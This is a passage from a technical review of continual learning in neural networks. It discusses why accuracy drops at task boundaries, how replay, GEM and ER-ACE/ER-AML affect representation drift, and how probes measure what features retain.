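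Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues found deeper drops with momentum on several benchmarks. Clearing the optimiser's accumulated history at each boundary often made the drop smaller but did not remove it. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) separates the current gradient from the accumulated history in models that learn text-classification tasks one after another. Over the course of training, the history tended to increase the loss on old answers, while the current gradient tended to reduce it. The harm came mainly from older gradients of the new task, so a network can keep getting worse at an old task even when its latest gradient would protect it.

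### Why GEM does not fit

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which corrects any step that would raise the loss on a stored task, should avoid the problem. It requires the new-task gradient to lie within 90 degrees of the gradient on each stored task. This condition depends only on the angle, so an old gradient of length 0.01 constrains the step as much as one of length 1.

In the two-weight example, this works almost perfectly. The old gradient is zero at the start, so GEM takes the same first step as replay, and a − b becomes 0.01. From the second step on, the old gradient is nonzero, so GEM can remove the part of each step that would widen the difference. Both weights then rise together, and a − b stays at 0.01 until the model has learned the new task.

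GEM did not prevent the drop in accuracy in a real network, and its drop on Split-MNIST was larger than ordinary replay's. To see why, De Lange and colleagues treated GEM's correction, the difference between the corrected and the original gradient, as its old-task gradient. After the task boundaries, this correction was substantial and much larger than replay's old-task gradient, so GEM was detecting conflicts and correcting for them. At the start of the third and fourth tasks, however, it also fell close to zero for a few updates, which left the new task almost unopposed. These near-zero corrections resemble the explanation for replay, but the large corrections at other moments do not, and De Lange and colleagues leave the question open.

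The two-weight example leaves out at least two things that could matter here. Its gradients are exact, whereas GEM estimates the old gradient from a limited sample of stored images. When that gradient is very short, its direction is hard to estimate because most of the estimate is noise. GEM's condition also guarantees that the old loss won't rise only if the step is very small. A large step across a curved loss surface can raise the old loss even if the angle was acceptable at the start.

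### With all the old data available

Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven tested whether the drop comes from replaying too few examples in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023). They kept all the training data from earlier tasks and trained on it together with each new task's data. The old tasks' share of the loss grew with each task, and by the fifth task the new data made up only a fifth of the loss.

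Accuracy on the first task still fell sharply at each boundary. In Domain CIFAR-100, the network sorts images into 20 broad categories, and each task introduces new members of every category. Minimum accuracy on earlier tasks was 42.9%, and final average accuracy was 52.4%. With a buffer of 100 images per class and task, the figures were 33.2% and 48.6%. Replaying more data raised both figures but did not remove the drop.

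The gradient account explains this result well, because a network that has converged on all of the old data has a near-zero gradient on it, just as it would on a small buffer. The drop also occurs in the two-weight example, where the old loss is exact.

Replay, distillation and weight penalties can all be understood as ways to approximate the joint loss, meaning the loss over all tasks so far. Most research has tried to improve that approximation. Because the drop persists even with the joint loss itself, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven argue that researchers should also work on how a network optimises its objective.

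This only helps if the network can reach a joint solution without passing through a region of poor performance. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven thought it probably could, because earlier work had found that a straight line connects a single-task solution to the joint solution reached from it, and that the loss on the single task stays low along that line.

They then tried to find a better route with GEM's correction. They suspected that GEM had performed poorly because it trains on the new task alone and uses its stored examples only as constraints. So they applied the correction to the joint loss, either approximated by replay or computed from all the data. They registered their hypotheses and methods before running the experiments, so they could not adjust the test afterwards to suit their idea, which makes the result more informative.

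The results were mostly negative. On Rotated-MNIST with replay, GEM's correction raised minimum accuracy from 83.1% to 84.1% and final accuracy from 91.9% to 93.7%. On Domain CIFAR-100 with replay, it reduced minimum accuracy from 33.2% to 7.2% and final accuracy from 48.6% to 23.9%. On Split Mini-ImageNet, final accuracy fell from 28.1% to 3.3%, even with all the old data available. A version of the correction that needs less computation, because it compares the update with one average gradient for the old tasks instead of a separate gradient for each, made almost no difference on any benchmark.

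These failures count against this particular correction, and against the idea that GEM's main problem was its objective. They don't undermine the argument that the route matters, because that argument rests on the drop under the joint loss. And the later optimiser from Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues reduced the drop without changing the objective.

In these experiments, networks that made only a single pass through the natural-image benchmarks showed no clear drop in accuracy, with or without all the old data. This fits the gradient account, because a network that has seen each image once has probably not converged, so its gradient on the old task is not close to zero at the boundary. But the single-pass runs also used a learning rate ten times smaller, which could also have prevented a drop. De Lange and colleagues did find severe drops in single-pass training on Split-CIFAR10, so incomplete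 convergence does not reliably prevent them.

### When the distribution never changes

Lee and Storkey saw accuracy drop between chunks of data with the same mix of classes, but their network could replay at most a buffer of old examples. In *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues (2024) let the network keep training on all the old examples. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and randomly split each dataset's training images into two halves. They trained a ResNet-18 on the first half, typically for about 100 passes, and then on both halves together. The only change in the data at the boundary was the addition of 25,000 new images from the same distribution.

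Test accuracy nevertheless fell from 89% to 74% on CIFAR-10 and from 65% to 38% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy took about 3,500 to 4,500 updates, or roughly five passes through the combined data, to rise fairly consistently above its old level. When the network trained on only the second half of the data, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell further, from 65% to 20%. Including the old data therefore prevented some of the drop, but far from all of it. The drop was also larger when the first task contained a smaller share of the data.

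Kamath and colleagues then checked whether a path without high loss existed. They took the weights at the boundary and the weights after further training, and tested networks at many points on the straight line between them. The loss stayed low along the line, although training itself had passed through a region of high loss. This confirmed for their setting what Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven had only supposed. The result doesn't show how to follow the line during training, because its endpoint was known only after training had passed through the high-loss region.

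Such a line may not always exist. Pusch and colleagues found that two reinforcement-learning algorithms also did poorly on the straight path. For one of them, DQN, the dip during training was no larger than the dip on that path.

After the task boundary, Kamath and colleagues measured accuracy on the current mini-batch of 64 images just before and just after each update, along with test accuracy. The updates improved accuracy on their own mini-batches, but test accuracy still fell.

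The gradient account explains why new images dominate the updates even when they come from the same distribution as the old ones. After 100 passes the network has fitted the first half closely, so those images produce little gradient, but it still gets about a third of unseen CIFAR-100 images wrong, so the new ones produce more. It is harder to see why this would reduce accuracy. The new images come from the same distribution as the test images, so updates that reduce the loss on them should, on average, reduce the test loss too, whereas in the two-weight example the new task pulled the model away from the old solution.

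The harm must then come from the steps themselves. For a single update with learning rate η, the change in test loss is approximately

−η × (g_test · g_batch) + ½η² × g_batchᵀ H g_batch

where g_test is the gradient of the test loss, g_batch is the gradient on the batch, and H is the curvature matrix of the test loss. The first term is negative on average and represents real learning. The second is positive wherever the surface curves upwards, and the peculiarities of 64 particular images make it larger, because noise that averages out in the first term does not average out once squared. If the batch gradient suddenly becomes long and noisy, as it plausibly does when unseen images arrive, the second term can outweigh the first. Momentum, which Kamath and colleagues set at 0.9, would add to the effect. This explanation is consistent with their measurements, but they did not test it, and they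 state that they offer no new explanation of the drop.

Work on language models suggests that larger training steps can harm a model even without a new kind of data. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the step size, towards the end of pretraining and raise it again when they resume. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that raising it again increased the loss even when training continued on the same dataset, the Pile, a large collection of English text. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), under one learning-rate schedule, the loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1 when training continued on the Pile, and by 0.35 when it moved to a different dataset.

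## How do new classes push the features of old classes out of place?

New images dominate the first updates after a task boundary. In *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022) studied how these updates affect the features of old images when the new task brings new classes. They trained networks online with replay and found that a few updates on new classes were enough to badly disturb the features of the old ones.

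By the end of task A, the features of each old class form a cluster, with the 0s in one place and the 1s in another. Each class also has a class vector, which is its column of weights in the output layer. The vector for "0" points towards the cluster of 0s, so images with features in that cluster get a high score for "0".

When the first 2s and 3s arrive, the network has never had to separate them from anything, so its existing layers often place their features near the old clusters or between them. The class vectors for "2" and "3" are still random. Caccia and colleagues saw the old clusters move during training, rather than stay mostly in place while the new images moved away. They attribute this to the combination of the overlap and the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

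### One new image between two old classes

Suppose an image of a 2 has features h midway between the two old clusters. The network gives it a probability of 0.5 for "0", 0.5 for "1", and almost nothing for "2" or "3". The gradient on each class score is again the probability minus the target, and the gradient on the class vector for class c is that difference times the features:

(probability of c − target for c) × h

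The vectors for "0" and "1" therefore each have a gradient of 0.5h. A training step with learning rate η subtracts 0.5ηh from both, which pushes them away from the new image. The vector for "2" has a gradient of −h, so the same step moves it towards the image by ηh.

For a stored image of a 0 with features k, the score for "0" falls by 0.5η(h·k) and the score for "2" rises by η(h·k). If h·k is 0.7 and the learning rate is 0.1, the lead of "0" over "2" shrinks by about 0.1. With a batch of ten such new images whose gradients add up, it shrinks by about 1. The lead of "0" over "1" doesn't change, because both scores fall equally. This fits the earlier observation that old images tend to be misclassified as new classes. The damage also depends on how much the features overlap. If the new image's features were at right angles to those of the old 0, h·k would be zero and the old image's scores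 would stay the same.

The features move as well. The gradient on h is 0.5 times the vector for "0", plus 0.5 times the vector for "1", minus the vector for "2", so the step moves the new image's features away from both old class vectors. This is right for a 2, but the network can only do it by changing weights that it also uses for old images. If an image of a 0 has similar features, they are likely to move in the same direction, away from the vector for "0".

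The remedy is to leave the old classes out of the loss on incoming images. If the current batch contains only 2s and 3s, softmax divides the probability between "2" and "3" alone. The table compares the two gradients for the same image, assuming the network still gives the new classes equal probability.

| Class | Probability, all classes | Gradient, all classes | Probability, old classes removed | Gradient, old classes removed |
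|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | +0.5h | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5h | none | 0 |
| 2 (correct) | about 0 | −h | 0.5 | −0.5h |
| 3 | about 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5h |

The push on the old class vectors is now exactly zero, and moving a new image away from "0" and "1" no longer lowers the loss. The old features can still change, because training 2s against 3s changes the shared layers.

### Two losses that protect the old classes

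Caccia and colleagues built two methods on this idea. The simpler one is experience replay with asymmetric cross-entropy, or ER-ACE. Its loss is

cross-entropy on replayed images, over all classes seen so far + cross-entropy on incoming images, over the classes in the incoming batch

It needs no more computation than ordinary replay. It also needs no signal that a new task has begun, because the labels in the batch determine which classes count.

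The other method, experience replay with asymmetric metric learning (ER-AML), compares incoming images with other images instead of with class vectors. For each incoming image, the loss is

−log [ s(image, positive) / sum of s(image, other) over positives and negatives ]

Positives are images of the same class, and negatives are images of other classes. The function s is the exponential of the cosine similarity between two feature vectors, divided by a temperature. The loss is low when an image is close to its positives and far from its negatives. Positives can come from the incoming batch or the buffer, but negatives can only come from classes in the incoming batch. A new image of a 2 is therefore never pushed away from a stored image of a 0. Replayed images get a cross-entropy loss over all classes, as in ER-ACE.

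If the incoming loss never compares a 2 with a 0, the network has to learn the difference from replay. After each update, the new images become candidates for the buffer. Once stored, they return in replayed batches, where the loss covers old and new classes together. A replayed 2 that looks like a 0 still pushes the "0" vector away, but by then the network has usually had some time to learn separate features for the 2s, and replayed 0s counteract that push.

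The new classes also enter the buffer slowly. Caccia and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which gives every image seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. On Split-CIFAR10, each task has about 10,000 images, which arrive in batches of ten. Ten batches into the second task, about 1% of the images seen so far are new, so a buffer of 200 holds about two of them. By the end of that task, the share is about half. The new classes are introduced this gradually only if replay images are sampled from the whole buffer. Some replay methods exclude the current task's classes, which under ER-ACE would remove the main signal for telling old classes from new.

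An earlier method, SS-IL, restricts the loss on replayed images as well as on incoming ones, so no part of its loss compares classes from different tasks. Without that comparison, it did worse than random guessing on the current task in tests by Caccia and colleagues. Ordinary replay learned the current task very well but disrupted the old ones. ER-ACE was in between, learning new classes more slowly than ordinary replay.

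### Drift from one update to the next

To measure the movement directly, Caccia and colleagues compared an image's features before and after a single update:

drift of x = ‖ f(x) after the update − f(x) before the update ‖

Here f(x) is the feature vector divided by its length, so only its direction matters. The drift is 0 if the direction doesn't change and 2 if it reverses. Small values are nearly equal to the angle of rotation in radians, so a drift of 0.032 means the features turned by about 1.8 degrees.

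*Reducing Representation Drift in Online Continual Learning* (Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports the average drift of stored images over the second task of Split-CIFAR10. Drift was 0.032 per update with ordinary replay, 0.030 with ER-AML when negatives could come from any class, and 0.025 with ER-AML as designed. These differences are small relative to the spreads, which were 0.018 for replay and 0.006 for the other two. Averaging over about a thousand updates also obscures the rise in drift just after a task boundary. Plots of drift at each update show that this rise was much higher with ordinary replay than with ER-AML or ER-ACE.

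The gradients follow the same pattern. As the second task began, the gradient on the features of old classes rose sharply when those classes could serve as negatives, but fell when negatives came only from the incoming batch.

The choice of negatives also had a large effect on accuracy. With 20 stored images per class on Split-CIFAR10, ER-AML ended at 28.5% when it used negatives from all classes, hardly better than the 26.7% for ordinary replay, and at 41.9% when it used negatives from the incoming batch. This is better evidence for the explanation than the drift averages, because the two versions of ER-AML differed only in their negatives.

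Class imbalance is a rival explanation. A learner that replays ten old images for every ten new ones shows the network far more of each new class than of each old one, and restricting the loss might help only by correcting for that. Caccia and colleagues tested this by replaying more images as the tasks went on, up to 40 per batch, so that every class appeared equally often. SS-IL, which was designed to correct for imbalance, still scored higher than ordinary replay, by 30.3% to 21.0% with 20 stored images per class and by 39.1% to 37.8% with 100. Imbalance therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least when the buffer is small.

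### Why a small buffer cannot undo the damage

The advantage of the two methods depends on how much old data the network can replay. The table gives final accuracy on Split-CIFAR10 in percent, averaged over ten runs. "Augmented" means the network trained on randomly altered copies of the images.

| Stored images per class (in total) | Replay | ER-ACE | ER-AML | Replay, augmented | ER-ACE, augmented | ER-AML, augmented |
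|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (50) | 19.7 | 35.6 | 30.9 | 28.4 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 20 (200) | 26.7 | 42.6 | 39.2 | 40.3 | 43.4 | 47.7 |
| 100 (1,000) | 38.7 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 55.7 |

ER-ACE with 50 stored images did better than unaugmented replay with 200. For comparison, a network that trained once on all the images in shuffled order reached 62.7%.

Ordinary replay has to correct the features of old classes after new classes have displaced them, using only the stored images. The displacement affects every old image, but with five stored per class, the correction may reach only those and their close neighbours, rather than all the thousands of old images the network no longer has. A larger buffer covers more of each old cluster, so a correction that works for the stored images is more likely to work for the rest. Caccia and colleagues found that ordinary replay recovered from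 the first displacement only when its buffer was much larger.

They also looked for this mismatch between stored and unseen images. For each stored image, they found the most similar unseen image of the same class, measured by the cosine between their features. The similarity was consistently higher with ER-ACE than with ordinary replay, especially for the oldest tasks. Under ordinary replay, the stored images of those tasks had become poor representatives of their classes.

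The results with augmentation support the same conclusion. Shifting and flipping the stored images makes them harder to memorise, and this improved ordinary replay by 9 to 14 points. It also cut ER-ACE's lead at 20 images per class from 16 points to 3. The size of that effect is uncertain, though, because Caccia and colleagues reported a lead of about 7 points in the same comparison in 2021.

The misplacement can last for the whole task. In a run with 20 stored images per class, Caccia and colleagues projected the features and class vectors into two dimensions at several points during the second task. After 100 updates with ordinary replay, the old class vectors were far from their own images, while with ER-ACE and ER-AML they were still close. Ordinary replay had not realigned them after 400 updates. By the end of the task, it had grouped the images into clusters again, but the class vectors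 still didn't match the clusters. The projections don't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the features and how much from the output layer.

### When new classes arrive gradually

If the harm comes from the features of new classes landing among those of old ones, it should occur even without a sharp boundary between tasks. Caccia and colleagues tested this by letting the classes of Split-CIFAR10 overlap in time. Each class gradually became more common in the stream, then rarer, and a batch of ten images contained two classes on average. With 20 stored images per class, final accuracy was 32.1% for replay, 44.5% for ER-ACE and 45.6% for ER-AML. With 100 per class, it was 42.7%, 50.2% and 55.2%, respectively.

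An appendix repeats the test with different amounts of overlap. Its figures for two classes per batch are lower, at 25.7%, 36.2% and 40.4%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. But the ranking is the same at every level of overlap, and ER-ACE always leads replay by about 10 points.

When each batch contains only one class, the softmax for incoming images gives that class a probability of 1 whatever the features are, so the incoming part of ER-ACE's loss is zero. The network then learns almost entirely from its buffer. ER-ACE still reached 32.8%, against 23.1% for ordinary replay. With so few stored images, training directly on the incoming images under the ordinary loss seems to have done more harm than good.

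### Later tests

Other researchers have since confirmed the benefit, but it is smaller when ordinary replay is well tuned. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* tuned each method separately on Split-CIFAR100 with 20 tasks. With 500 stored images, final accuracy was 20.8% for ER-ACE and 15.7% for replay. The gap narrowed to 29.9% versus 28.2% with 2,000 images, and to 35.1% versus 34.9% with 8,000. This is consistent with a large buffer repairing most of the damage by the end of training. Worst-case accuracy, which also counts low points during training, was still 3.6 points higher for ER-ACE with 8,000 images.

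ER-ACE does not remove those low points. Caccia and colleagues show a run in which accuracy didn't fall at the first boundary, but Soutif-Cormerais, Carta and Van de Weijer (2023), in *Improving Online Continual Learning Performance and Stability with Temporal Ensembles*, tested after every batch through all five tasks of Split-CIFAR10. With 1,000 stored images, ER-ACE raised final accuracy from 37.5% to 50.2% and worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 34.6%. The gap between final and worst-case accuracy, as a share of final accuracy, hardly changed, from 31.0% to 29.9%. Some of that gap is noise, but most of the improvement evidently came from higher accuracy overall rather than from proportionally shallower dips.

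Researchers were still using the idea in 2026. *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026) removed the restriction from ER-ACE and found that it had added 5.39 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.16 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of images of 200 kinds of object. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) applies a similar restriction and notes that it prevents updates to the vectors of absent classes.

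Whether old features should be protected depends on what data the learner has. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) calls ER-ACE's approach conservative. In the paper's setting, fresh images of old classes keep arriving alongside images of new ones, so its method trains on both together and lets the features of both change. That seems reasonable, because fresh images guide training much better than a few stored ones that the network may have memorised.

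*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) gives another reason not to treat all drift as damage. In its experiments, replay kept accuracy on earlier tasks high even though the features for those tasks moved. A penalty that tied the first task's features to their old positions reduced drift and preserved accuracy on that task, but stronger penalties made the network worse at learning new tasks. ER-ACE is less restrictive because it lets old features move and removes only one unhelpful cause of movement, their chance overlap with the features of untrained classes.

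### Drops without new classes

This explanation applies only when new classes share an output layer with old ones, so it can't explain every drop at a task boundary. De Lange and colleagues also found a drop on Rotated-MNIST, where no class is new after the first task. ER-ACE could do little about that drop, because when a batch contains all ten digits, there is no class to exclude and the loss is the same as in ordinary replay.

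The drops in networks with a separate output layer for each task are an even clearer case. In these networks, training on the 2s and 3s doesn't change the vectors for "0" and "1", which is the protection ER-ACE tries to provide, so the drops must come from changes to the layers the tasks share.

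## Is knowledge lost from the features or only from the output layer?

Features can change without losing any information. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* with an example in which two features trade places. Suppose every image of a 0 has the features (1, 0), every image of a 1 has the features (0, 1), and the class vectors for "0" and "1" are the same two pairs. Each image then scores 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. If training on a new task swaps the two features, the network misclassifies every image. But swapping the two class vectors as well would restore perfect accuracy, so the features are as useful as before.

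### Two tests of the features

A linear probe is a new output layer trained on frozen features. The researcher pauses training, freezes everything below the output layer, fits a fresh output layer to the old task's data, and measures its accuracy on test images from that task. Davari and colleagues define

representation forgetting = probe accuracy before the new task − probe accuracy after it

and fit a new probe each time.

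A nearest-mean classifier needs no gradient descent. It averages the features of known images from each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average:

predicted class = the class c with the smallest ‖ f(x) − μ_c ‖

where f(x) is the feature vector of image x and μ_c is the average for class c.

Both tests need labelled examples of the old task. A probe fitted to thousands of old images therefore measures what the features could support, not what the network can do by itself, and a learner that still had those images could replay them instead. The nearest-mean classifier can work with fewer examples because it estimates only one average per class. But it works well only if each class forms a compact cluster, so it can fail on classes that a linear probe would separate. Both tests can also miss information that only a more complex classifier could extract, so a low score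 doesn't prove the information is gone.

Both tests can distinguish lost information from a mismatch between the features and the output layer, but they can't show whether the features or the output layer changed. They give 100% in the example with swapped features, and they would also give 100% if the features had stayed the same and training had swapped the class vectors.

### What a new output layer recovers

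Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without protection against forgetting on CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks of ten classes, with a separate output layer for each task. Accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% right after the network learned it to 20.8% at the end of the sequence, but a linear probe on the final features reached 64.8%. With replay of 20 stored images per class, final accuracy was 61.3% and probe accuracy was 76.0%. Replay therefore raised ordinary accuracy by about 40 points, but probe accuracy by only 11.

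Later tasks leave an old task's separate output layer unchanged, so movement of the features must have caused the unprotected network to lose the 44 points that the probe regained. Describing this loss as forgetting "in the output layer" would be misleading, even though a new output layer repairs it.

In the same kind of setting, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (*Diagnosing Catastrophe*, 2023) tested how simply the features had moved. They rotated, shifted and uniformly rescaled the new features to match the old ones as closely as possible, then applied the original output layer. This recovered about half as much accuracy as fitting a new output layer. The remaining mismatch came from changes in how the images were arranged relative to one another, which a new linear layer could still accommodate. The linear layers they fitted recovered all but a small part of the lost accuracy.

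In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) allowed any linear map from the new features back to the old ones. On two-task versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the map restored most of the accuracy of a classifier fitted to the old features. It restored all of the accuracy only when the network had trained with Learning without Forgetting, the distillation method described earlier. The other networks, including one that used replay, had lost something that a linear map could not recover.

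### The nearest-mean classifier across a task boundary

These studies mostly tested networks at the ends of tasks, after the sharpest part of the drop. Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues compared two classifiers during training in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100, each with 100 classes split into five or ten class-incremental tasks. The network made 100 passes through each task, with 2,000 stored images for replay. After every pass, they classified the test images twice, once with the network's own linear output layer and once with a nearest-mean classifier on the same features. Training was identical for both, so any difference in accuracy came from the classifier.

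The nearest-mean classifier computed its averages for old classes from the stored images. A second version, the "oracle", used all the old training images, which a real learner would not have. In the table, "drop" means the largest fall in accuracy on old tasks while the network learned a new one, expressed as a percentage of the accuracy before the boundary.

| Benchmark | Drop, linear layer | Drop, nearest-mean | Drop, oracle | Final accuracy, linear layer | Final accuracy, nearest-mean | Final accuracy, oracle |
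|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 54.0 | 23.9 | 13.9 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 63.0 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 21.0 | 31.1 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet100, 5 tasks | 61.6 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 40.5 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet100, 10 tasks | 49.2 | 20.0 | 12.1 | 32.4 | 45.0 | 51.2 |

On the first task, accuracy with the linear layer likewise fell sharply at the boundary and then partly recovered, while accuracy with the nearest-mean classifier fell much less and ended higher. Łapacz and colleagues conclude that the linear output layer is the main contributor to the stability gap, since accuracy dropped two to four times as much with it as with the oracle. They treat the oracle's remaining drop as an upper bound on the share caused by the rest of the network.

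An imbalance in the training data put the linear layer at a disadvantage, which accounts for some of this. On CIFAR-100 with five tasks, each new task brought 10,000 images, against 2,000 stored ones for all the old classes together. This biases a trained output layer towards the new classes, while an average doesn't depend in the same way on how many images each class has. Łapacz and colleagues also tested SS-IL, which compares classes only within their own task. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, the linear layer then finished slightly ahead of the nearest-mean classifier (31.8% versus 31.1%), though its drop was still larger (36.1% versus 21.1%). When they replayed all the old data, the nearest-mean classifier was only slightly more stable, and average accuracy was similar. The linear layer's weakness therefore depends heavily on how much old data it trains on.

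Untrained class vectors for the new classes seem to be a smaller part of the problem. Łapacz and colleagues trained the new output layer alone for a few passes before letting the rest of the network change, and saw no benefit.

The timing of the tests also limits what the experiment can show. With five tasks, one pass through a CIFAR-100 task takes roughly 80 to 90 updates, but De Lange and colleagues saw accuracy collapse within ten updates. The features could have become less separable during those first updates and recovered before the first test.

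### Do moving features contradict this result?

Caccia and colleagues found that old features move sharply just after a boundary. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, found something similar in networks without replay. They tracked the average features of old classes along the directions that separate the classes in current training. Soon after a task switch, the old averages had almost no component left in those directions, like the averages of classes the network had never seen.

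This doesn't contradict the result from Łapacz and colleagues, because the nearest-mean classifier recalculates its averages from the current features at every test. If the cluster of 0s moves, its average moves with it, and the 0s remain closest to their own average. A linear layer that hasn't adjusted to the move misclassifies them. In the comparison, this error therefore counts against the linear layer, even when the movement of the features caused it. The oracle's remaining drop can put a bound on how much separability the features lost, but not on how much harm their movement did. A researcher could measure that harm by keeping the averages fixed at their values from before the boundary, so that they no longer follow the features.

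An experiment in the same paper suggests that feature movement matters. It trained a pretrained network to recognise aircraft models in ten tasks, and in one version the layers below the output had a learning rate ten times lower than the output layer's. The drop with the linear layer shrank from 62.2% to 27.0%. If the output layer alone were responsible, slowing the layers below it should have helped much less. The nearest-mean classifier's drop also shrank, from 23.0% to 10.4%, so slower features probably stayed more separable as well.

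Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the size of the replay buffer and found that even a small buffer kept old classes linearly separable in the features, but the output layer needed far more stored data to use that separation. The gap closed only when the network replayed nearly everything. They attribute the gap to the many boundaries that fit a small buffer. With five stored 0s and five stored 1s, many lines separate the stored images perfectly, but most of them cut through the clusters of unseen images. The gap was much smaller when each task had its own output layer.

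### How much of what survives came from the old task?

A probe may also score well on the old task by using features the network did not learn from that task. A network trained only on 2s and 3s has probably learned to detect strokes and curves, so a probe could use its features to tell 0s from 1s fairly well.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, raise this objection to Davari and colleagues and others who found little forgetting in the features. They measure the loss relative to what the network gained from the task:

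relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

For example, if a probe reaches 60% accuracy before the task, 80% just after it and 62% at the end, the network has lost 90% of what the task added, though the absolute loss of 18 points may look mild next to the 80% peak. The ordinary output layer starts near chance, so its relative and absolute losses are more similar.

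Hess and colleagues trained a network on 19 tasks from MiniImageNet, with five classes each and no protection against forgetting. Except for the first few tasks, the features lost nearly everything they had gained from a task, as the output layer did. To find out what remained from the early tasks, they trained further networks on the same sequence with one task left out. Just after the original network had learned that task, a probe on its features was 12 to 23 points more accurate on the task than a probe on the features of the network that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the difference was at most 2.3 points, and usually too small to distinguish from zero. The knowledge that survived could therefore have been learned from the other tasks.

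Anthes and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion. Their network's probe accuracy on a task jumped when it learned that task, and stayed above the level before the jump while it learned several more. But later tasks can improve the features for an old one, so accuracy could stay above that level even if the network had lost everything specific to the old task. The networks that skipped a task are a stricter control, because they also benefit from the later tasks.

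The features a network loses would evidently have helped it with new tasks as well as old ones. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after each task and fitted a probe to the combined features of all the copies, so that nothing could be forgotten. Leaving aside the gain from the first task, these features improved accuracy on a task outside the sequence by 27.4%, compared with 9.3% for the single network.

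### Recoverability in two studies from 2026

Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *The Stable Recovery Manifold*, tested how well a ResNet-18's first task could be recovered as the network learned ten CIFAR-100 tasks in sequence. They trained it without protection against forgetting, with 50 passes per task, and fitted a new output layer for the first task after every stage. The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from 77.0% to 9.4%. The refitted layer averaged 69.6% across the ten stages, even though the main directions of variation in the features had turned by an average of 65 degrees by the end.

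The paper proposes that the knowledge survives in a stable set of about eight directions out of 512. Its evidence is that the refitted layer needed between seven and nine directions to keep 90% of its accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a linear layer for ten classes can use at most ten directions, whatever the features are like, so a count in that range is unsurprising.

They also report that three measurements together explain 82% of the variation in recoverability, and that recoverability falls as rotation increases (correlation −0.862). These figures come from only ten stages of one training run, during which rotation rose steadily, so anything else that changed steadily would also correlate with it. One of the three measurements is linear probe accuracy, which is almost the same as the recoverability it is meant to predict. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility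 Collapse* (Trivedi and Melwani, 2026), an earlier paper with a similar set-up, found much weaker correlations of −0.236 and −0.339 between drift and how much probe accuracy remained.

The earlier paper also gives a reason to take the objection from Hess and colleagues seriously. First-task accuracy fell from 54.8% to zero, and a new output layer restored it to 41.5%. But a probe on the first block of layers reached 66.9%, more than the full network had ever achieved on the task. General low-level features were evidently enough for good accuracy. Neither paper included a network trained without the first task for comparison.

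Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, instead tested how quickly a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, relearns forgotten facts. A network that has kept something of a forgotten fact should relearn it faster than a fact it never knew. Zhou invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium" and gave each three training histories. In the first, the model learned the fact. In the second, it saw both names equally often but never together, and in the third it learned a wrong answer. All the models then trained on about 3,000 new facts without replay, and Zhou retaught them the original ones.

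After 100 steps on the new facts, when forgetting was near its peak, the model relearned the earlier facts faster than it learned facts whose names it had only seen separately. This held in all three repetitions. The advantage averaged 0.177 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 54%. It saved roughly 0.7 of an update, or 18% of the 3.7 to 4.0 updates needed to teach a completely new fact. Learning a wrong answer gave no advantage, so familiarity with the question alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

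This control for general knowledge is more careful than using a probe score alone, but the effect is small and forgetting was only partial. The previously learned facts still had higher probabilities when relearning began, though the effect remained after statistical adjustment for this. Relearning also changes every layer, so the experiment can't show whether the remaining knowledge was in the features, the output layer or elsewhere.

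### When drift does no harm

Some changes in the features don't affect the network's answers. Since the scores are h(x)ᵀW, adding a vector d to the features leaves every score the same if dᵀW = 0. With 512 features and ten classes, at least 502 independent directions satisfy this condition. Rotating the features and the output layer together also leaves the scores the same, since (Rh)ᵀ(RW) = hᵀW for any rotation R.

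Neuroscientists reserve "representational drift" for harmless changes. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a lasting change in how a brain or network represents a task, without any change in performance on that task, and calls it forgetting if performance falls. In mice, individual neurons in the hippocampus gradually change which places they respond to, even in a familiar environment, while the information in the population as a whole often stays fairly stable. Machine-learning researchers, including Caccia and colleagues, use the term more broadly, for any change in the features of old inputs.

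Van der Veldt and colleagues see drift as a by-product of learning, with no obvious benefit for stability. They argue that replay and distillation permit harmless drift because these methods correct a network's answers but leave its weights free to change. Penalties on changing important weights work against such drift.

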